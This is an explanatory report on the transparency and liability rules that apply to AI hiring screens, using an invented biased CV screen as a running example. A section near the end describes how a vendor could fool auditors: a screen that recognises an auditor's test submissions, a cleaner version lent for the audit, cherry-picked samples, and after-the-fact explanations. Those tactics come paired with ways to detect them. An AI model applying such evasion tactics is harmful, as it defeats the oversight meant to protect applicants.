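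The same article requires data to be as free of errors as possible. This may help less with bias, because the label "rejected" is accurate even if the recruiter who turned the applicant down was prejudiced.

Before selling the screen, the vendor must write technical documentation showing that the screen complies with the Act. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The vendor must keep the documentation up to date and retain it for ten years after the screen goes on the market. The documentation is meant for public authorities, so neither the haulage firm nor an applicant receives a copy. The Act lets makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the screen beforehand.

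The hiring screen must also be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 12 lists what the logs must contain for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, including the times of each use and who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring tools, whose logs need only support certain purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. An applicant's score and the cut-off on that day would seem necessary for monitoring, but the article does not mention them.

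The haulage firm receives instructions for use, which must cover the screen's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must include results for particular groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate". A vendor of a hiring tool would probably struggle to justify omitting results for women and men, but could more easily defend omitting the source of its labels.

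The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the firm's own duties. The firm must follow the instructions, monitor the screening system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

A six-month retention period could be too short for the rejected applicant. Suppose the firm rejects her in March and deletes the log in September. In October, she meets two other women it rejected after career breaks. The vendor's documentation would still exist, but the record of her score and the cut-off might not. An equality body comparing women's and men's selection rates over two years would have the same problem.

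Under Article 77, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), equality bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI products for any documentation that the Act requires, if they need it to do their job. Where necessary, the authority must obtain it from the vendor or the firm without undue delay. This is probably the best way for a body that judges discrimination to get the vendor's account of its labels.

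### What suppliers must hand over

The vendor cannot document a foundation model it has never inspected. *Article 25* of the EU AI Act therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with a model, tool, service, component or process. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

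The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule, which in the case of hiring tools will apply from December 2027. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A model company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to

3% × €10 billion = €300 million

while a vendor with a turnover of €20 million could face at most €600,000.

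Under the article, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by converting a general chatbot into a tool for screening CVs, becomes the provider. The original provider must give it adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted access for testing. These obligations don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a hiring vendor with all of a provider's duties and no right to this help. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, although a model company can always refuse to sell to hiring vendors.

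These agreements cover only the vendor's direct suppliers. The contractor that wrote the prompt for the synthetic CVs supplied the data company, so the vendor needs no agreement with the contractor. It is even debatable whether a batch of CVs counts as a "component" or a "service". Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring the vendor to manage the origin of its data, which gives it a reason to ask the data company where the CVs came from. But the Act gives the vendor no right to question the contractor.

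### When these duties begin

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
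| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendment for only postponing its requirements. The delay means that for sixteen more months, nobody has to keep these records for decisions about job applicants.

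The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Under the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy can keep selling the same type and model. If the vendor sells its screen to one employer in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged screen to a hundred more in 2029 without preparing technical documentation. Public authorities' systems lose this exemption in 2030, but a private employer's system can keep it indefinitely.

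This could discourage vendors from correcting their systems. A vendor that corrects its labels and retrains its screen may have to comply with all the duties, because that could count as a significant design change, while a competitor that leaves its faulty labels alone would remain exempt. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change, so a cautious vendor might delay a correction until the authorities issue guidance.

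### The model company

Under the Act, the provider of a foundation model (a "general-purpose AI model" in the Act's terms) must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

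Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, evaluate a model through an online interface or by examining its source code, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment did not postpone any of these powers. Angene (2026) reports in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* that on 31 July the Commission confirmed the 2 August start date.

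For now, EU law binds the model company more firmly than the vendor. That would hardly help the rejected applicant, because the penalty on employment gaps came mostly from the vendor's labels. A complaint involving both companies could also have two investigators. Only the Commission can supervise general-purpose models, while a national authority would usually supervise a screen that an unrelated vendor built on one. The amendment gives the Commission authority over both the model and the screen only if the same corporate group made them, with some exceptions.

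### An explanation for the applicant

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people seriously affected by a high-risk AI system's output the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The haulage firm could argue that its screen does not count as high-risk before then.

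BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from the research group AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives that right.

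The GDPR's version covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The haulage firm rejects applicants on the score alone, so the applicant could rely on that version today. If a recruiter read every CV and considered the score along with it, her case under the GDPR would be weaker, and Article 86 could add to her rights.

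In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer could not afford it. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

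The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

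It might therefore be enough to tell the rejected applicant that the same CV without the two-year gap would have scored 74. The haulage firm could find this out without the vendor's records. The ruling makes individual decisions easier to challenge, but it doesn't make the earlier stages of the chain more transparent.

The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law cannot provide that trade secrets always prevail. This is an example of transparency to a forum, since a judge can read material that the applicant and the vendor's competitors never see.

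### When missing evidence counts against its owner

A judge can also decide a case without the full facts if the law settles who loses when evidence is missing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for people injured by defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut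 either presumption.

An invented case shows how the presumption changes a company's incentives. A patient claims €50,000 from the maker of a diagnostic program that overlooked her illness. The maker thinks that she would win 40% of the time if the court saw its records, and 20% of the time if it did not. Without the presumption, the average cost of each choice is

disclose: 0.4 × €50,000 = €20,000

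withhold: 0.2 × €50,000 = €10,000

so the maker saves money by withholding its records. If the presumption raises her chance of winning to 90% when the maker withholds them, withholding costs €45,000 on average, and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice.

The directive would not help the woman the haulage firm rejected. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability. A patient whose kidney disease went untreated because of a biased medical program could claim for the injury, but an applicant rejected because of bias could not claim for lost wages. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made other kinds of claims easier to prove, including discrimination claims, but the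 Commission abandoned it in 2025.

European discrimination law has long had a similar rule. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a trade union showed that a Danish company paid men 6.85% more than women on average, under a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how their wages were set. The Court of Justice held that in such a case the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court decided that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

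If a court applied *Danfoss* to the hiring screen, the applicant could win without anyone discovering where the penalty came from. She would have to show that the firm selected women much less often than men and that nobody could explain the process, and the firm would then lose unless it could justify the result. This is an exception to the idea that liability depends on transparency, but somebody would still have to produce the selection rates, as with the sealed screen. The Danish union had wage figures, whereas a rejected applicant usually knows only about her own case.

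### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts rely more on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. The most important test for hiring software so far is a case against Workday, whose products help employers manage recruitment. Derek Mobley sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. He and the plaintiffs who have since joined him allege that its screening tools discriminated against them and similar applicants on the basis of race, age and disability. They later added claims of sex discrimination.

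Workday had not rejected Mobley for a job at Workday itself, so the court first had to decide whether an applicant could sue the software's supplier. It rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that the company recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, who had plausibly delegated to it their usual task of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

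*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin. Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also held that Workday can be directly liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. If the same principle applied to the invented vendor, it could not defend itself by arguing that the haulage firm made the final decision.

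Lin allowed plaintiff Jill Hughes's allegation that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as signs of illness and screen people out on that basis. This resembles the case of the rejected applicant, because a penalty on employment gaps could have the same effect. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because she had not authorised either addition.

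In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Workday could not immediately appeal the decision to allow the age claims. None of these rulings establishes that the tools discriminate. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing describes a motion to dismiss as "a legal 'So what?'", because it tests whether the plaintiffs would have a case even if everything they alleged were true. Workday denies the allegations.

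### The evidence in *Mobley*

To prove their case, the plaintiffs need to know how the tools treated different groups. In May 2025 they asked for all the applicant data of several organisations. According to the court's order in Counsel Stack's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Workday replied that it did not own the data and that handing it over might violate privacy laws. The court also ordered Workday to identify employers that used the tools, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

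On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the main disputes over evidence. The table is based on the summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers selected the data in order to give legal advice |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
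| Workday's reports on its own workforce and its compliance documents as a federal contractor | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so the documents bear on what it knew about disparities |
| Applicants' names | No decision needed | The plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need names |

The ruling on customers' data shows how splitting information among companies along a chain can obstruct a lawsuit. Workday referred the plaintiffs to its customers for the data, while some customers that had already received formal demands from the plaintiffs referred them back to Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to work out a solution together but did not order one.

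Pooled data could decide such a case, as in the earlier example of twenty employers whose figures were conclusive only when combined. If the vendor does not have to produce the data, the plaintiffs must get it from each of the twenty companies, some of which will object, and then make the records comparable. This may cost more than most rejected applicants could pay.

The ruling on bias tests rests on attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. Beeler accepted that the tests were done to obtain legal advice and had no business purpose, and she noted that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had issued an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias, but Beeler concluded that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Under this reasoning, a company can tell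 customers that it tests its product for bias and still withhold the results from people who were rejected through its use.

For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's blog, advise companies that use AI in hiring to conduct bias tests under their lawyers' direction. If many companies follow that advice, applicants will obtain few such tests through discovery. The protection has some merit, since a company might stop testing if it knew every bad result would become evidence. Secret tests can also lead to real corrections, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

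If the law required Workday to test its tools for bias and document the results for an authority, as the EU's AI Act will require of the hiring vendor, the company would find it much harder to argue that it ran the tests only to get legal advice. The plaintiffs' one clear success on 29 May involved documents of roughly this kind, which employers and federal contractors prepare because of government requirements.

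### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by these systems. Deployers would also have had to carry out regular impact assessments recording a system's purpose, data, performance and any risk of discrimination. The legislature delayed the law, then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, dates from May 2026.

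| Duty | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Provide documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people about the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Explain unfavourable decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Yes | Yes |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

If the haulage firm were in Colorado, the rejected applicant would benefit from most of what remains. She would know that software had scored her CV, and she could learn that the gap had counted against her. She could also ask for a person to reconsider, who might well decide that two years at home with a child are irrelevant to work in a dispatch office.

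Supporters of the new law can argue that these are the parts people use. Impact assessments are expensive, especially for small employers, and many would have gone unread. "Reasonable care" is vague, so a company could spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. Discrimination in hiring remains illegal under other laws, and an applicant can still rely on those, perhaps with the firm's explanation as evidence.

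The case against the new law is that it removed the duties that would have made someone look for a pattern across applicants. A hundred women could each receive an accurate explanation and a fair review without anyone comparing their selection rate with men's. A human reviewer who sees one CV at a time will not notice that the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. Most rejected applicants probably never ask for a review, so the faulty labels would still affect them even if every reviewer were excellent.

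This is worse because only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that office can investigate only a few companies. Impact assessments would have helped it choose which ones. The new law still requires some documentation, but a developer can't document disparities it has never looked for.

### Developers who pass on liability in Britain

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion from Colorado's legislature and called for more duties on the companies that build AI systems. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some harms and no body coordinating them. The harms it heard about included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

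The committee recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The law would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the others according to their risk, with strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights. The committee thinks the duty to prevent harm should fall on those best able to prevent it. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

The committee's complaint that developers pass liability on to deployers applies to the invented hiring case. A British applicant would normally bring her discrimination claim against the haulage firm, because it was the employer. If she won, the vendor's contract could stop the firm from recovering the money from the vendor, which would then have little reason to correct its labels.

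The committee's principle would need records to work well, because a regulator would have to examine both companies' files to distinguish the effects of the vendor's faulty labels from those of the firm's choice of cut-off. Parliament could also make unenforceable any contract term that passes on liability for discrimination. If the firm then sued the vendor for the vendor's share of the liability, the court would have to determine what each company had contributed, and the vendor's records would be the obvious source of evidence.

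## Disclosure that is false, unusable or rightly withheld

The vendor's records would help a court only if they were accurate and contained the disputed fact, and a duty to disclose guarantees neither. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws on AI training data. The specification gap is between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap is between those requirements and what companies publish. Even if companies disclose everything accurately, an impact gap remains if nobody acts differently.

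### Food labels and California's training-data law

Campaigners often call for "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well nutrition labels work. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled foods and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, nevertheless stopped random checks. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a false label.

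Disclosures about food should be easier to check than disclosures about AI, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a tin of soup but not the contents of a model's training data.

Labels can also change conduct in unintended ways. After US law made producers declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly protect itself by listing so many thousands of data sources that few readers would notice the one that mattered.

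California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. Supporters of the bill hoped it would help reduce bias, and the California Labor Federation backed it because employers might use AI in hiring and evaluating staff. After industry groups objected, legislators limited the bill to generative AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". A program that only scores CVs may therefore fall outside the law. The law would cover the foundation model the program was built on, but a reader could hardly tell from a high-level summary whether that model had learned to mark down applicants for employment gaps.

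OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published documents. OpenAI's mentions public data, partners' data, material from users and trainers, and synthetic data, a description that would fit many large language models. Google uses one brief statement for products including its advertising tools, YouTube and Gemini. Anthropic gives the most detail and tries to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train models. Another developer, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

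AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admitted to training on copyrighted books could face a far more expensive lawsuit, so a vague summary is safer.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with bias more directly, because it requires employers to publish results for different groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

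An independent auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For tools that produce scores, the "selection rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose the haulage firm's hundred men and hundred women have a median score of 67 on the hiring screen.

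| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score of 67, which the audit uses | 54 | 46 | 0.85 |
| Cut-off of 70, which the firm uses | 40 | 26 | 0.65 |

The firm could publish an accurate ratio of 0.85 while selecting women at 0.65 times the rate of men.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of whether employers obey. In late 2023, 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

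The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it secret. It may have emailed its notices, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are breaches, and outsiders can't tell them apart. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

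Employers have this much discretion because of how the city defines a hiring tool. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. It would clearly apply to the haulage firm, which rejects people on the score alone. If the firm told its recruiters to give the score and a phone call equal weight, the law would no longer apply, even though the software would still mark applicants down for the same gaps. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes proposed state bills that would close this loophole and let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers.

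It would also help if every large employer had to state whether it used such a tool and, if it thought the law did not apply, explain why, because saying nothing would then be a breach.

Some employers probably withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the 2023 reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would miss that mark. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The fine for one violation that lasts all year is at most

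$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

while an unfavourable report could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a later and larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain many ratios, but it shows that employers do publish some unfavourable results.

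The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 pass, 100 women, of whom 45 pass, and 25 people whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If all 25 were women, the true ratio could lie anywhere between

all fail: (45 ÷ 125) ÷ 0.50 = 0.72

all pass: (70 ÷ 125) ÷ 0.50 = 1.12

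Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The method deliberately makes an extreme assumption about the missing people. If they belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any information about the tool in use. The law allows invented test data when real data is too scarce, and in one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also allows employers to pool their data, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results.

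New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller added that DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Enforcement depended on complaints, and an applicant who never receives a notice does not know there is anything to complain about.

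The city has promised to do better, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff. That describes the agency's work as a whole, and more inspectors will improve enforcement of Local Law 144 only if they look for tools that employers have not disclosed.

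### Canada's register

A central register saves people from searching hundreds of websites. In November 2025 Canada's government published one that lists 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as status and vendor, and coded the written descriptions for information about the algorithm, office procedures and human judgement. One researcher coded the entries first, and the other three discussed the codes. The team did not measure how often researchers coding independently would agree, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

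An entry gives a system's name, purpose, main users, status, capabilities, data sources, developer and intended results, and whether it uses files of personal information. These fields show that 86% of the systems are for government employees and that Microsoft supplies 46 of them. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the data.

The entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, how freely they can disagree with it, or how often it errs. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry hardly explains how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag leads to a closer look or practically decides the outcome.

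Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, is not listed by name in the register, despite years of public criticism. It may be listed under another name or fall outside the register's definition of AI. In either case, people whose applications it helped to process cannot look it up by name.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people can contest. Canada separately requires that automated decision systems be assessed and the results published, but they cite a study of 303 automated tools that found public assessments for only 4%. Still, the register is useful as an index, because few people will ask about a system they have never heard of. A lawyer who sees SSAName3 listed can ask the border agency for the system's error rates.

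### How a biased system can pass an audit

A company that wants to mislead an auditor can show a different system from the one it uses. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The hiring vendor could lend the auditor a version trained on corrected labels and keep selling the old one. It could also program the screening tool to ignore employment gaps whenever one account submits many nearly identical CVs, since an auditor might do that but few real employers would.

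Selective data can produce a good result from an unchanged system. The screen's ratio at the haulage firm's cut-off is 0.65, but a random sample of 100 men and 100 women has about a 16% chance of showing a ratio of 0.80 or more. If the vendor draws ten separate samples and publishes the best, its chance of having at least one such result is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%

Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models in this way. An auditor can prevent it by choosing the sample, or by requiring the vendor to specify its sample before anyone sees the results.

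An explanation can also mislead if the company writes it after the decision. Many simple rules will reproduce most of a complicated program's decisions, and a company can pick whichever sounds best. Suppose the vendor tells a regulator that the screen favours people who have worked at least six of the past seven years. The rule sounds relevant to the job and is consistent with the rejection of the applicant, who has worked five. But the screen actually deducts four points for each year of any employment gap, however long ago it was.

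A regulator can expose this by testing cases in which the stated rule and the real one would give different results. Under the vendor's stated rule, two CVs that differ only in a two-year gap a decade ago should get the same score, so the explanation is false if one scores eight points less.

### Ways to verify a disclosure

An auditor can check in several ways whether a company is telling the truth, but none of these checks can show by itself that a system is fair.

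| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying records | The preserved system produces the logged decisions | Whether the log is complete | Storing old versions and applicants' data |
| Sealed log | Nobody has altered the entries since sealing | Whether they were true when written | Little computing, but an outside body must hold the seals |
| Cryptographic proof | A secret model meets a stated test | Whether the test was a good one | Heavy computing and rare expertise |
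| On-site inspection | What was running that day, and how staff use it | What happens on other days | Expert inspectors and disruption |

A replay need not be large. Suppose the vendor secretly used another version for 5% of decisions, and that each of those decisions came out with a different score. An auditor who reruns 60 randomly chosen decisions has a good chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

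The auditor must choose the decisions from a complete list, and applicants' rejection emails can help confirm that the list is complete. If the program gives different answers for the same CV, the auditor also needs to allow for that variation.

For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems in their jobs. One respondent described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log whose seals are held outside the organisation would show both sets of changes.

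The vendor could use a cryptographic proof to demonstrate a ratio while keeping the model secret. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses the test CVs. The vendor runs them through the model and gives the auditor a checkable proof that the committed model achieves a ratio of at least 0.80 on those CVs. The vendor must also attach a proof to each real decision to show that it has not switched models since.

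These proofs can take far more computing than the decisions themselves, and Shen and colleagues list faster methods as a task for future research. A proof is also limited by the test it covers, so one based on CVs that differ only in their names would miss the penalty for gaps.

Similar methods could verify training data. A developer would commit to its dataset before training and then prove that every training step used only that data. It could instead train inside an enclave, a sealed part of a chip that certifies which program it is running, but outsiders would then have to trust the chip's maker. With either method, the vendor could show that it used the CVs it declared, but not that the recruiters' labels were fair. Under a commitment, a CV with one word changed would also count as a different document.

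An inspector at the haulage firm could copy the version of the software in use, compare it with the vendor's commitment, and ask recruiters when they last overruled a score. The software has no record of overruled scores if nobody logged them. But such an inspection requires people who understand both AI and hiring, and Shen and colleagues observe that government agencies have few AI experts, if any.

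### Good reasons for secrecy

Privacy is a good reason not to publish applicants' CVs, but deleting personal data altogether can make bias harder to find. Chappidi and colleagues note that in a British case about police face recognition, deleting the images of people the system had not matched made it harder to test the system's fairness. It is often a better compromise to keep such data for a limited time and let very few people see it.

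Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a training recipe that cost millions to develop, but a poor one for withholding results, because a competitor cannot copy the screen from knowing that it passed 26 of 100 women. A company can also keep information from competitors while disclosing it to judges, as the EU Court of Justice recognised in its ruling on credit scores.

The vendor might also fear that applicants would game the screen. If it announced that the screen deducts four points for each year out of work, people could stretch the dates of earlier jobs to hide a gap. Applicants with paid advisers would probably learn to do this first. But if the screen rewarded a useful qualification, publishing this would encourage people to earn it, which employers should welcome. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for criteria that are easy to fake, but secrecy does not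 fix the weakness of a hiring tool that depends on them.

The case for withholding information is more persuasive where the people under scrutiny are trying to evade the law. A smuggler could exploit a border system's exact rules for flagging parcels, and Das and colleagues accept that some vagueness about security systems in Canada's register may be deliberate. Error rates by nationality would help a smuggler much less, and the public could use them to check whether officers needlessly stop travellers of some nationalities more often than others.

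These reasons apply to particular facts and readers, which is the argument for graded access. The hiring companies could divide their information as follows.

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The public | That the firm uses the screen, who supplies it, its purpose, and selection rates by group |
| The applicant | Also her own score, the cut-off and the reasons for her result |
| The haulage firm | The source of the labels, test results by group, known limits and changes between versions |
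| An auditor or regulator | The labelled CVs, the system itself, its prompts and the full logs, under a duty of confidentiality |

Graded access would give the applicant most of what she can use without exposing anyone else's CV, but the public must rely on the regulator to read the restricted files carefully. In New York, it took a second public body to discover how much the first had missed. A regulator should therefore publish its findings and methods even when it cannot publish the evidence, and another body should be able to repeat its checks. Shen and colleagues also want disclosure laws to help journalists, academics and non-profit groups interpret the material for everyone else.

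### What record-keeping does to organisations

Records can change how people work even if no outsider reads them. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", adapting Philip Agre's 1993 term for reorganising work so that computers can track it. Someone first divides an activity into recordable units. Staff must then work in ways that fit those units, and eventually they adjust their behaviour to the record.

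Suppose the haulage firm wants evidence of human oversight, so it makes recruiters choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrule a score. Accepting a score takes one click, while overruling it takes two minutes and may prompt a question from the manager. Recruiters might then overrule fewer scores, so a measure meant to document their judgement would discourage them from using that judgement.

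In the survey, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some colleagues had become more careful or started to take documentation seriously. But 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and one described staff who "became depressed and less focused". Sixteen said their organisation had to record information it would rather not.

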